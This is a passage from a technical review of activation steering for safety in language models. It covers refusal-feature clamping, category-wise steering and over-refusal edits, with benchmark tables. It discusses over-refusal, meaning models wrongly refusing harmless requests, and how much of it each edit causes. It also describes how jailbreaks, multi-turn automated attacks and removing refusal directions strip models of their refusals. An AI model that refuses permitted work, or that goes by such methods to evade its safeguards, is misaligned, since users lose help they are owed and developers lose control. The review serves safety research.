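Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 added 5 points of correct refusals and 28 points of wrongful ones, and halved accuracy on GSM8K. The raw MMLU scores also understate the loss, because guessing on four-option questions gives a score of about 25 per cent. The unsteered model scored 44 points above that level, and the model clamped at 12 scored only 11 points above it.

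The system prompt achieved about a third of the feature's gain on WildGuard's harmful prompts and left the model's abilities almost unchanged. But on XSTest it made the model refuse more than half of the harmless prompts, well above the rate at either clamp value. For a general assistant, the feature's better resistance to WildGuard's disguised requests is probably not worth losing 10 points on MMLU and 13 on GSM8K.

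### Why unrelated abilities fell

O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the steered model's benchmark answers, so over-refusal does not explain the lost accuracy. The model answered wrongly more often, and on MMLU it picked option C far more than any other. At a clamp of 12, accuracy fell in every subject, by between 5 points in college mathematics and 54 points in high school world history. The unsteered model scored only 35 per cent in college mathematics, so its score there had little room to fall. The difference between the two drops therefore does not show that refusal is more closely related to history than to mathematics.

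The autoencoder's imperfect copy of the activations was not the main cause of the damage. Running the model on that copy without steering lowered its MMLU score by about 2 points and slightly raised its GSM8K score. The damage was also not specific to refusal, since amplifying the philosophy feature could lower accuracy even more. It also led the model to name Alan Turing as the creator of the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. These results fit Xu and colleagues' account of why large pushes do harm.

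Some features do much more damage than others for the same size of push. At a clamp of 12, the chosen feature cut GSM8K accuracy to 36 per cent, while the runner-up cut it only to 77. The training settings keep all the decoder directions at the same length, so a clamp of 12 moves the activation about equally far for any feature that was inactive. The size of the push therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and the team could find out which directions were more harmful only by running the benchmarks.

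O'Brien and colleagues also tried a version of the rescaling that Anthropic had suggested. They multiplied the feature's value by a constant before the autoencoder discarded all but the 32 largest values. At a factor of 100, refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts rose from 22 to 33 per cent, while refusals of its harmful prompts did not change. At a factor of 500, MMLU accuracy was 1.8 per cent, which is so far below chance that the model must usually have failed to give a valid answer. The feature apparently has small values on ordinary exam questions, and rescaling amplified those too.

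Clamping features to lower values worked better. The team repeated the search in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found a feature that raised refusals of WildGuard's harmful prompts from 60 to 73 per cent when clamped to 1.5. Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 3 to 7 per cent, MMLU fell by about 2 points and GSM8K rose slightly. At a clamp of 4, GSM8K accuracy was below 1 per cent. In Phi-3 Mini, clamping both refusal features to just 4 cut the success of one class of automated attack from 54 to 13 per cent and lowered MMLU by 3 points. The heavy losses in the main results therefore come partly from aiming for a very high refusal rate on difficult prompts.

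### Wrongful refusals when harmful requests are rare

WildGuard's percentages give harmful and harmless prompts equal prominence, but a deployed model receives far more harmless requests. Suppose that it receives 10,000 requests, that 1 per cent of them are harmful, and that it refuses them at WildGuard's rates. A clamp of 10 would lead it to refuse 32 more of the 100 harmful requests and 3,425 more of the 9,900 harmless ones. Each extra correct refusal would cost about 106 wrongful ones. In general, if p is the harmful share of requests,

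wrongful refusals per extra correct one = ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (rise in harmless refusals ÷ rise in harmful refusals)

The first factor depends only on who uses the model, and equals 99 when p is 1 per cent. The second depends on the edit. The table applies the formula to several of the edits O'Brien and colleagues tested. Both rises are in percentage points, measured on WildGuard.

| Edit | Rise, harmful | Rise, harmless | Wrongful per correct |
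|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini, chosen feature at 10 | 32.3 | 34.6 | 106 |
| Phi-3 Mini, chosen feature at 12 | 37.7 | 62.3 | 164 |
| Phi-3 Mini, runner-up at 12 | 20.8 | 13.4 | 64 |
| Phi-3 Mini, system prompt | 11.2 | 12.1 | 107 |
| Llama 3.1, refusal feature at 1.5 | 13.0 | 3.8 | 29 |
| Llama 3.1, refusal feature at 2.5 | 20.2 | 8.8 | 43 |

The system prompt and the clamp of 10 produce nearly the same number of wrongful refusals per correct refusal, but they differ in how many correct refusals they produce. The averages don't show that raising the clamp from 10 to 12 would add about 511 wrongful refusals for each additional correct one.

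The real figure would differ, mainly because many of WildGuard's harmless prompts use role play or hypothetical scenarios that make them resemble disguised harmful requests. Everyday requests seldom do, and the steered model would probably refuse few of them, since it refused nothing on the ability benchmarks. If the clamp raised the refusal rate for everyday requests by only 1 percentage point, it would add about 3 wrongful refusals for every correct one.

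Other differences push the figure up. Many real harmful requests are blunt, and Phi-3 Mini already refuses most of those. On XSTest, whose harmful prompts are undisguised, the clamp of 10 produced only about three more correct refusals in 200. Applying the same formula to XSTest's rates gives nearly 1,000 wrongful refusals per correct one, though a gain of three prompts is too small for a reliable estimate. The share of requests that are harmful matters just as much. If it is one in a thousand, WildGuard's rates give about 1,070 wrongful refusals per correct one.

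Besides causing wrongful refusals, steering lowers accuracy. If the harmless requests were as difficult as MMLU questions, the 10-point fall in accuracy would add about 1,000 wrong answers to the same 10,000 requests, or 31 for each extra correct refusal. Most of the wrongful refusals and lost accuracy disappear under conditional steering, which O'Brien and colleagues tried with a separate classifier that flagged unsafe prompts.

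### Uneven benefits across harmful topics

A feature found with one prompt about a weapon raised refusal across WildGuard's many categories. Its benefits varied more in longer conversations. O'Brien and colleagues had another model try to obtain harmful content over several turns, in 90 to 110 conversations on each of five topics. Clamping the feature at 10 lowered the average success rate of these attempts from 56 to 43 per cent. The rate fell by 38 points on one topic and rose by 4 on another. It fell by 11 points on the topic of the original prompt, slightly less than the average, so finding a feature with a prompt on a topic does not ensure good coverage of that topic.

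The rise of 4 points is well within chance, since with about 100 conversations before and after, the difference has a standard error of around 6 points. A more serious problem is that the appendix reports a second set of results for what appears to be the same system prompt, with an average success rate of 71 per cent, compared with 29 in the main results. O'Brien and colleagues take this discrepancy as a sign that it is difficult to use a language model as the judge. If the measure can vary this much, even a change of 38 points on one topic is uncertain.

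A second kind of automated attack on the same five topics gave a different ranking. At a clamp of 10, its success rate fell on every topic, by between 39 and 63 points. The largest fall was on the topic where the multi-turn attempts had become slightly more successful. A gap in coverage may therefore depend on both the topic and the form of the request, and an editor who tests each topic in only one form could easily miss it.

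### SafeSteer: one direction for each category of harm

Editors can also divide harm into categories beforehand and make an edit for each. *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models* explored such category-specific directions, and Ghosh, Ziser and colleagues (2025) developed them further in *SafeSteer*. The conference version, *A Simple Yet Effective Method for Non-Refusing Context Relevant Fine-grained Safety Steering* (Ghosh, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025), reports the same main results. One of its motivating examples is a character in a crime-themed game who has to discuss some crimes while the developer restricts other subjects.

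Ghosh and colleagues use the difference of averages from the first section, here safe texts minus unsafe texts from one category. They compute it from the activations of the attention part of one layer, layer 14 of 32 in most experiments, and add a multiple of the resulting direction there at every token. They aim for a safe answer that stays on topic rather than a refusal. When asked for the easiest way to win a fight, the unsteered model began its list with killing the opponent, while the steered model advised fighting fairly.

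The method doesn't specify which safe texts to use, so Ghosh and colleagues compared two kinds. They took harmful questions from three of the 11 categories in CatQA, which has 50 questions per category. For category-specific safe examples, they had GPT-4 change each harmful question as little as possible to make it harmless, such as by turning a question about committing billing fraud into one about preventing it. For generic safe examples, they used everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4 judged unsafe.

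| Model and category | Unsteered | Category-specific safe examples | Generic safe examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, adult content | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Llama 2 7B, hate, harassment and violence | 80% | 65% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B, physical harm | 80% | 55% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B, adult content | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B, hate, harassment and violence | 92.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B, physical harm | 80% | 0% | 0% |

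In these figures, the generic examples do at least as well in every case and much better in two. Ghosh and colleagues infer that closely paired safe examples may be unnecessary, which would make category edits easy to build. But the figures are the best results from several layers, and each category has at most 50 questions, so one answer changes a rate by at least 2 percentage points.

Some of the zeros may also come from broken text. Ghosh and colleagues print a random sample of steered answers from Llama 2 7B. Three of the four produced with generic safe examples are strings of repeated words such as "the" and "and". All three come from hate and physical harm, the two categories that fell to zero. The fourth, from adult content, is readable, and in that category the edit hardly reduced unsafe answers. A judge limited to "safe", "unsafe" and "unsure" is unlikely to label a string of repeated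 words unsafe. The quality scores did not clearly show the problem. Coherence for hate and physical harm fell modestly, from about 2.3 to 1.9 or 2.0 on a scale that normally runs to 4, while the helpfulness score rose.

The two sets of safe examples probably also produce vectors of different lengths. When the safe question is a minimal rewrite of the harmful one, the subtraction cancels the topic and leaves a short vector for the difference between harmful and harmless intent. The topic stays in the vector when the safe text is a recipe or a grammar exercise, which probably makes the vector longer. With the same multiplier, this vector would push the model harder and also steer it away from the subject. If so, the comparison is partly between a weak edit and a strong one. Ghosh and colleagues could have tested this by scaling both vectors to the same length. The choice of safe texts also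 affects how broad the edit is, since a direction away from all talk of violence is broader than one away from harmful requests about it.

Results on a second dataset, BeaverTails, were steadier because Ghosh and colleagues tested 150 to 200 prompts in each of three categories. All the safe examples for this dataset were generic. In Llama 3 8B, the share of unsafe answers fell from 61–85 per cent to 3 per cent or less in each category. In Llama 2 7B, it fell only to 32–58 per cent. The difference between the two models was larger than any difference between categories, so an editor can't assume that a method tuned on one model will work as well against the same harms in another.

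The team also steered Llama 2 7B Chat, which has had extensive safety training. Average helpfulness rose slightly in two categories and fell in the third, but each change was much smaller than the variation between answers. The two competing methods did worse. This comparison covers only the quality of answers, because the model was already fairly safe. All the scores come from prompts in the harm categories, so they don't measure over-refusal and can't be compared with the 40.63 per cent in Phi-3 Mini.

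### Harms outside the list

Ghosh and colleagues used a separate steering direction for each harm category and left for future work whether a direction transfers to other categories. Their results cover three of CatQA's 11 categories and three of BeaverTails' 14.

There is some reason to expect partial transfer between harm categories. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) repeatedly computed refusal directions from samples of 32 refused harmful prompts and 32 answered harmless ones. Directions from the same category were nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) of typically 0.95 or more. Directions from different categories were less similar. Each category's direction is therefore stable across samples and distinct from the others, though similarity between directions is a poor guide to their effects.

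Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?*, tested transfer directly. Their method, CAM-Steer, has a direction and a detector for each of seven BeaverTails categories, including hate speech, privacy violation and self-harm. The detector for category k compares the prompt's activation with the average unsafe and average safe activation, and turns the difference into a risk score wₖ between 0 and 1. The method then combines the category directions gₖ in proportion to their scores:

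combined direction = Σ wₖ gₖ

The method rotates the activation towards the combined direction without changing the activation's length, and rotates it further when the scores are higher. If every score is zero, the method leaves the activation unchanged.

The share of harmful prompts that Qwen3-8B handled safely rose from 86.43 to 93.79 per cent on the seven listed categories, a gain of 7.36 points. Wang and colleagues then applied the same seven directions to BeaverTails' other seven categories, such as terrorism, animal abuse and misinformation. The rate on those categories rose from 94.07 to 95.57 per cent, a gain of 1.50 points. Gains in individual categories ranged from zero for controversial political topics to 3 points for terrorism and for non-violent unethical behaviour.

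The unlisted categories started higher, so they had less room to improve. A fairer comparison is the share of unsafe answers that the edit removed, which was 54 per cent in the listed categories and 25 per cent in the unlisted ones. In the unlisted categories, unsafe answers fell from 83 to 62 in 1,400 prompts. Even this comparison may overstate the transfer, because BeaverTails often gives a prompt several labels. Some of the terrorism prompts, for instance, may also have counted as violence, which was on the list. The result also doesn't show where transfer fails. The detectors may not have responded to unfamiliar harms, or they may have responded but applied directions that did not suit those harms.

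Wang and colleagues also replaced the seven detectors and directions with a single pair computed from all the categories together. On the listed harms, this broader edit did worse in all three models, by 5.8 points in Qwen3-8B, 4.8 in Llama 3.1 8B and 1.3 in Gemma 2 9B. Not all of the narrower edit's advantage came from having separate directions. When they kept the seven detectors but gave all seven directions equal weight, the loss was only 1.9 points in Qwen3-8B and 2.6 in Llama. They did not test the broader edit on the unlisted harms. An editor choosing a level most needs that comparison, because a broad edit that is slightly worse on known categories could still be preferable if it covers new ones better.

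Steering by harm category can also fail on categories that are on the list. Wang and colleagues retested SafeSteer, giving it the true category of every prompt, which a deployed system would have to predict. In Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the average safe rate from 72 to 82 per cent, but the rate for sexual content fell from 88.5 to 75.5 per cent. SafeSteer is designed to produce on-topic answers, so in a model with safety training it may replace refusals that were already safe. On prompts that combined four kinds of harm, the safe rate fell from 79 to 68.5 per cent. Qwen3-8B improved on the same prompts, so this failure is not inherent in category directions, but an average over single-category prompts would not reveal the failure where it occurs.

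O'Brien and colleagues edited only one unit of the autoencoder, but this still changed the model's answers to mathematics problems and history questions. Wang and colleagues limited their edit to listed categories of harm and avoided most of that damage, but three-quarters of the unsafe answers about unlisted harms remained. Someone who edits by category should therefore assume that an unlisted harm is mostly uncovered until a test shows otherwise.

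## Reducing over-refusal without weakening refusal of harmful requests

Amplifying the refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini made the model refuse many more harmless prompts. Developers often want the opposite edit, which stops a model from refusing harmless requests that look harmful but keeps it refusing harmful ones. Goyal and Daumé tested five ways of making such an edit on four models. Most reduced over-refusal with little effect on general abilities or on refusal of plainly harmful requests. But when the same harmful requests were wrapped in a jailbreak, every edit made the models less safe.

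### From one refusal direction to several

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) made refusal look like an unusually simple target for editing. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues computed one difference-of-means direction for each chat model they studied. Adding it made the models refuse harmless instructions, and removing it largely stopped them from refusing harmful ones. If this direction were the only control on refusal, an editor could turn all refusal up or down but could not reduce only the wrongful refusals.

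Later work found more than one direction that controls refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, identified several independent directions, as well as multi-dimensional cones in which every direction controls refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are too vague to answer or that treat the model as a person. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Adding any of them increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, and the choice of direction mostly changed the wording. For example, the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. At the strengths in their main results, most of the steered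 models refused at least 90 per cent of both kinds of prompt, so the directions had little room to differ. However, Joad and colleagues describe the same trade-off at weaker strengths. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also reports separate directions for these two kinds of refusal, and links them to different stated reasons for refusing.

An edit may not need every refusal direction that exists in a model. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B with one, two, three and five directions. One direction gave nearly as much control as five over refusals that come from safety training, and more than one choice of direction worked. Even five directions were not enough to control refusals that the prompt itself demanded ("refuse all requests"). Removing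 them had little effect in Llama and made Qwen's text incoherent. The directions for safety refusals also did little to suppress these instructed refusals, so "refusal" is probably too general a name for what any one of them controls.

The most important distinction for over-refusal is between refusing a request and representing it as harmful. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues compared activations at two places in the prompt. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations grouped by whether the instruction was harmful, regardless of whether the model then refused. At the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the formatting after the instruction, they grouped by whether the model refused.

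To test whether the harmfulness and refusal directions have different effects, Zhao and colleagues took harmless prompts and added a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from no to yes. Steering along the refusal direction usually left the answer at no, even though it ordinarily makes the model refuse. A model can therefore refuse a request that it internally represents as harmless, and an edit might remove that refusal without affecting how the model represents harm. *HARC* (2026) treats this separation as a weakness that jailbreaks exploit, and describes a fine-tuning method that couples the two directions.

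### How partial orthogonalisation works

Partial orthogonalisation, which Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, tries to remove only the wrongful part of refusal. It is one of several methods that use projection to protect a behaviour. It starts from three sets of requests: harmful, harmless, and pseudo-harmful, meaning harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Two subtractions of average activations give a direction for true refusal (t) and one for false refusal (f):

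t = mean of h over harmful − mean of h over harmless

f = mean of h over pseudo-harmful − mean of h over harmless

The two directions overlap, because pseudo-harmful requests share words and topics with harmful ones. Removing f as it stands would also remove part of what makes the model refuse harmful requests. The next step therefore scales t to length one and subtracts some or all of the overlap:

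w = f − λ (t · f) t

At λ = 1, w is perpendicular to t, and at λ = 0 it equals f. Values in between partially protect true refusal. (The appendix by Goyal and Daumé prints a different product, but their verbal description matches this formula.) The last step scales w to length one and removes it by directional ablation, so there is no steering strength to choose.

A small example with invented numbers shows the effect of the subtraction. Suppose that activations have two coordinates, measured from the harmless average, and that the model refuses when they add up to more than 1. Let t = (1, 0) and f = (0.6, 0.8). Before any edit, the model refuses both a harmful request at (3, 0) and a pseudo-harmful one at (0.6, 0.8). Removing f itself would move the harmful request to (1.92, −1.44), where the coordinates add up to 0.48, so the model would answer it. With λ = 1, the edit sets only the second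 coordinate to zero. The model still refuses the harmful request, which stays at (3, 0), but answers the pseudo-harmful one, which moves to (0.6, 0).

### Five methods on four models

Goyal and Daumé compared partial orthogonalisation with four methods that add a vector. Difference of means is the subtraction that most steering studies use. A linear probe takes its direction from a classifier trained to tell wanted from unwanted examples. A supervised steering vector is trained directly to make the wanted answers more likely, and ReFT-r1 combines this training with the probe's. None of these four has built-in protection for refusal of harmful requests, so Goyal and Daumé added such requests, paired with refusals, to the wanted examples. Each method had 256 training examples and 100 validation examples.

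They chose the settings that most increased compliance with pseudo-harmful requests relative to compliance with harmful ones. The validation measure did not include jailbreaks, so they could not use it to select settings that resist jailbreaks.

The tests cover efficacy and all three kinds of specificity. Efficacy was measured by how often the model complied with pseudo-harmful requests from PHTest, which also supplied training examples, and from the hard part of OR-Bench, which did not. The tests of general specificity were MMLU, GSM8K and a measure of fluency. For control specificity, the model answered plainly harmful requests from JailbreakBench, and a classifier, Llama Guard 2, judged whether the answers were harmful. For robust specificity, the model received 2,500 disguised requests, made by putting each of 25 jailbreak texts in front of each of 100 harmful requests. The table gives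 the scores of the unedited Llama 3.1 8B and the change under each method. All scores run from 0 to 1, and "safety" is one minus the harm score.

| Method | PHTest compliance | OR-Bench compliance | MMLU | GSM8K | Safety, plain | Safety, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Difference of means | +0.08 | +0.15 | −0.07 | +0.05 | −0.04 | −0.28 |
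| Linear probe | +0.10 | +0.32 | 0.00 | +0.02 | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| Supervised steering vector | +0.04 | −0.21 | −0.08 | +0.03 | +0.01 | −0.19 |
| ReFT-r1 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.03 | −0.23 |
| Partial orthogonalisation | +0.09 | +0.57 | −0.01 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.25 |

Partial orthogonalisation does very well on the tests that most steering studies run, but it makes the model much less safe on disguised harmful requests. Compliance on OR-Bench rose from 0.43 to 1.00, so the model complied with every hard prompt, and MMLU accuracy barely changed. Safety on plain harmful requests fell from 0.97 to 0.94, a difference of at most three requests, since JailbreakBench has only 100. Safety on disguised requests fell from 0.55 to 0.30, which in a set of 2,500 raises the number of unsafe answers from about 1,125 to 1,750.

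These are absolute changes. The paper's text gives the fall in this model's robustness as 35 to 55 per cent, which is relative to the starting value of 0.55. The absolute losses range from 0.19 to 0.30.

The perfect score on OR-Bench should be read with some caution, because the measure counts any answer without a typical refusal phrase as compliance, even an evasive one. A perfect score also doesn't show whether the edit was stronger than necessary. A milder edit might have led the model to answer nearly as many harmless requests with less loss of safety.

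The supervised steering vector increased over-refusal on OR-Bench, yet safety on disguised requests fell by 0.19. An edit meant to reduce over-refusal can therefore weaken a model's resistance to jailbreaks even if it fails to reduce over-refusal on new prompts.

In the other three models, the losses under partial orthogonalisation were smaller.

| Model | OR-Bench compliance | Safety, plain | Safety, disguised |
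|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.43 → 1.00 | 0.97 → 0.94 | 0.55 → 0.30 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.52 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.93 | 0.60 → 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.64 → 0.92 | 0.95 → 0.96 | 0.92 → 0.83 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.35 → 0.55 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.50 |

For partial orthogonalisation, the ratio of safety lost on disguised requests to compliance gained on OR-Bench is between 0.3 and 0.5. No other method has a clearly lower ratio in any of the four models, and in Llama 3.1 8B the next best, the linear probe, has a ratio of 0.9. If over-refusal is worth reducing by steering, partial orthogonalisation is the best of the five methods.

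Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on who uses the model. Suppose 1 per cent of requests are harmless ones resembling OR-Bench's hard prompts, and 0.1 per cent are disguised harmful ones. In 10,000 requests, Llama 3.1 8B would answer 57 more of the harmless ones and give two or three more unsafe answers. A developer might accept this if the unsafe answers contained mildly harmful material, but not if they concerned weapons.

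Adding refusals of harmful requests to the examples did not reliably make the edits safer. Without them, difference of means in Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.03 on plain requests and 0.28 on disguised ones, the same loss on disguised requests as with them. The linear probe lost only 0.01 on plain requests without them, compared with 0.10 with them, but it also gained less on OR-Bench (0.12). The supervised steering vector changed most. Without the added refusals, it gained 0.32 on OR-Bench and lost 0.32 on disguised requests.

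Goyal and Daumé report the jailbreak results as averages, so a few of the 25 texts could account for much of the loss. They also left out autoencoder features, because earlier studies of steering with them had mixed results. The study therefore doesn't show whether a narrower feature would have done better.

### Why disguised requests lose their protection

Goyal and Daumé attribute the loss to where disguised requests lie in activation space. A jailbreak makes a harmful request look harmless, which moves its activation towards those of harmless requests. An edit that makes the model comply with requests in that region also affects the disguised request.

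Extending the invented example shows how this defeats the projection. A disguised harmful request at (0.7, 0.6) has a sum of 1.3, so the unedited model refuses it. Partial orthogonalisation keeps the first coordinate and deletes the second, which moves the request to (0.7, 0), and the model answers it. The method preserved the request's true-refusal component as designed, but that component was small, barely larger than the pseudo-harmful request's 0.6.

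The evidence for this account is a set of plots of the activations at the last token position in layer 20, drawn along the first two principal components, the two directions in which the activations vary most. Harmful requests preceded by a jailbreak lie close to harmless ones in these plots. However, the squared distance between two activations is the sum of their squared differences along thousands of components, and the plots show only two. Points that are separated in the plots are also separated in the full space, but points that overlap may still be far apart along a component the plots omit.

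The token position weakens the evidence further. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of the prompt mainly reflect whether the model will refuse. If so, successful jailbreaks should lie near harmless requests there simply because the model is about to answer both. They also found that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal but leave a strong harmfulness signal at the end of the instruction. A classifier they built on such signals correctly identified 75 per cent of persuasion-based jailbreaks in Qwen2, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. So the model's activations distinguish at least some disguised requests from harmless ones, and an edit that used activations at the right token might avoid treating those requests as harmless.

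A simpler explanation is also possible, and it needs no special overlap. The model starts far from complying with plain harmful requests and close to complying with disguised ones, so the same shift toward compliance changes its response to many more of the disguised ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, safety on plain requests fell from 0.97 to 0.94, a shift of about 0.7 in log-odds, and safety on disguised requests fell from 0.55 to 0.30, a shift of about 1.0. If disguised requests had shifted by only 0.7, their safety would still have dropped to 0.37. Most of the difference between the losses of 0.03 and 0.25 could therefore come from the starting points, although a change of three requests is too small to estimate the first shift precisely.

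This explanation doesn't work for the other models. In Qwen, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma, partial orthogonalisation left plain safety slightly higher than before, while disguised safety fell by 0.09 to 0.12. A common push can't raise one and lower the other, so in these models the edit must affect the two kinds of request differently, as Goyal and Daumé's account predicts. The table of results therefore supports their conclusion better than the plots do. Measuring the distances in the full space, at both token positions, would be a more direct test.

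The failure of all five methods may have a common cause further inside the model. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced which connections between a model's components carry the effect of a refusal vector. About a tenth of the connections accounted for 85 per cent of the effect. They also compared vectors from three methods, including difference of means, in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but they acted through circuits that overlapped by about 90 per cent. If vectors against over-refusal behave the same way, changing how the vector is computed will do little to preserve refusal of disguised harmful requests. This remains a conjecture, because Cheng and colleagues studied refusal of harmful requests, not over-refusal.

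### A parallel result for hallucinations

Goyal and Daumé repeated the experiment with a different target. Models sometimes ignore a text in the prompt when it contradicts what they learned in training, and the edit was meant to make them follow the text. In one example, the question is who won the 1994 NCAA basketball championship. The original text contains the correct answer, Arkansas, and an altered version replaces it with Duke. A third text, a distractor, is about Kentucky's win in 1996. The steered model should answer Duke when given the altered version, but Arkansas when given the distractor or no text.

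In Llama 3.1 8B, partial orthogonalisation raised the share of answers that followed the altered text from 0.35 to 0.55. Accuracy without any text fell only from 0.49 to 0.46, and MMLU accuracy fell by 0.03, but accuracy with a distractor fell from 0.46 to 0.24. All five methods reduced accuracy with a distractor in all four models. In Gemma 2 2B, they reduced it from an already low 0.14 to between 0.01 and 0.04.

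The training examples explain this failure. They contrasted following an altered text with ignoring it, and the protected examples had no text, so none included an irrelevant text that the model should ignore. Both "follow the text when it answers the question" and "follow any text" fit those examples equally well, and the edit produced something closer to the second, more general target. The over-refusal examples had the same gap. They included plainly harmful requests for the model to refuse but no disguised ones, so they fit both "comply with harmless requests" and "comply with requests that don't look plainly harmful".

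Adding distractors or jailbreaks to the examples would make the intended target explicit. Goyal and Daumé mention tuning on jailbreaks as a natural remedy, but warn that it may not generalize to new attacks. An editor who tries it should therefore keep some kinds of jailbreak out of the examples and test on those.

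## Side effects across nine kinds of behaviour and ways to limit them

Goyal and Daumé looked for side effects close to an edit's target, in harmful requests that differed from the protected ones only by a jailbreak. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, looked much further away, editing one kind of behaviour at a time and measuring the effect on eight others. Reasoning hardly changed, but social behaviours such as flattery often did, as did moral and political answers. An editor who wants to keep a broad target can try to limit such effects by applying the edit to fewer inputs, shrinking it on harmless ones, or removing the damaging part of the vector.

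### How SteeringSafety measures side effects

The benchmark groups 18 datasets into nine kinds of behaviour. Siu and colleagues aimed their main edits at five of these: refusal of harmful requests, implicit bias (measured with BBQ), explicit bias (agreement with toxic statements about groups), intrinsic hallucination (contradicting text in the prompt) and extrinsic hallucination (inventing facts). The other four are social behaviours, reasoning, epistemic integrity and normative judgement. Social behaviours include sycophancy, favouring particular brands, claiming human traits and trying to keep the user talking. Epistemic integrity covers common misconceptions and quietly altering an opinion the user wanted rephrased. Normative judgement covers short moral dilemmas and political views.

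Siu and colleagues edited Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with five methods, all of which use dense directions. DIM and ACE both compute a difference of means, but DIM removes the activation's component along that direction, while ACE resets the component to its average on the negative examples. CAA computes a difference of means from multiple-choice questions and adds it only at the tokens after the user's instruction. PCA and LAT add principal components. For each method, they searched for the layer and strength that most improved the target behaviour. In the standard setting, they rejected any edit that changed the model's next-token predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed amount.

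The edits reduced hallucination and bias, but the refusal edits deliberately made the models less safe by suppressing refusal. Siu and colleagues did not test edits that increase refusal, because earlier work had found that these make a model refuse everything. The unedited models also answered fewer than 5 per cent of the harmful prompts, which left almost no room for improvement.

Two formulas summarise the results. If y is the unedited model's score on a dataset and y′ the edited model's score, then

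effectiveness = mean of (y′ − y) ÷ (1 − y), over the target's datasets

entanglement = √(mean of (y′ − y)²), over all other datasets

The effectiveness score divides each gain by the room left for improvement, because gains are harder to achieve near the top of the scale. A rise from 0.90 to 0.95 counts as 0.5, while a rise from 0.20 to 0.25 counts as about 0.06. The entanglement score keeps changes in their original units, because dividing them in the same way would make a drift of 1 point on a dataset where the model scored 99 per cent count as much as a drift of 100 points on one where it scored zero.

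Squaring makes entanglement sensitive to large changes. An edit that moves one of nine datasets by 30 points and leaves the rest alone has an entanglement of 10, the same as an edit that moves all nine by 10 points. It also hides whether a change is good or bad. Siu and colleagues therefore split it into two parts:

entanglement² = harm² + benefit²

Of 990 changes outside the target, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. Harmful changes made up 84 per cent of the sum of squared changes, so they were typically larger as well as more common.

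### Which behaviours changed most

The table shows entanglement in percentage points, averaged over models and methods in the standard setting. The figure in brackets is the harmful share of the squared total. Political views are left out because neither direction counts as harmful.

| Behaviour measured | Suppressing refusal | Reducing hallucination | Reducing bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | target | 0.8 (70%) | 0.7 (87%) |
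| Hallucination | 3.2 (72%) | target | 2.2 (52%) |
| Bias | 2.8 (88%) | 2.9 (83%) | target |
| Social behaviours | 12.9 (99%) | 4.2 (62%) | 3.7 (67%) |
| Reasoning | 0.9 (93%) | 1.1 (91%) | 0.8 (85%) |
| Epistemic integrity | 6.6 (30%) | 3.1 (61%) | 3.1 (76%) |
| Moral judgement | 9.7 (92%) | 6.9 (90%) | 3.4 (93%) |

Reasoning moved by less than 2 points on average in every case. On a separate test with long texts, the largest change was 6.1 points, or 11 of 180 questions. Someone who tested only general abilities would therefore have concluded that these edits had almost no side effects. Suppressing refusal made the models more sycophantic and more likely to prolong conversations, and the largest loss on any social behaviour was 76 points. The effect of suppressing refusal on moral judgement and explicit bias ranged from severe in Llama to negligible in Qwen.

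The averages probably understate the side effects of refusal edits that work. DIM and ACE raised compliance with harmful validation prompts to between 54 and 80 per cent, but under the other three methods it stayed below 7 per cent. If those three weak edits contributed nothing to the 12.9 points for social behaviours, the average for DIM and ACE alone would be about 20 points.

The smaller figures for social behaviours may be partly noise. Each of these tests has only about 110 prompts, and GPT-4o judged the answers. If an edit changed one answer in ten at random, in either direction, the typical net change would be 3 percentage points on such a test and 1.4 on a reasoning test with 500 questions. Because the changes are squared, random ones don't cancel out. The values near 4 are therefore weak evidence that social behaviours are especially fragile, but noise can't explain a value of 12.9.

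Political answers changed unpredictably. Edits against hallucination moved them up to 25 points to the right and 28 points to the left. Edits against intrinsic hallucination reduced hallucination in both Gemma and Llama, but moved Gemma left and Llama right. In the standard setting, 67 per cent of Llama's answers to the political questions and 35 per cent of Gemma's were invalid, compared with 0.1 per cent of Qwen's. Siu and colleagues therefore scored these questions by which permitted answer the model assigned the higher probability. The shifts are real changes in those probabilities, but a user might not see changes of the same size in the model's replies.

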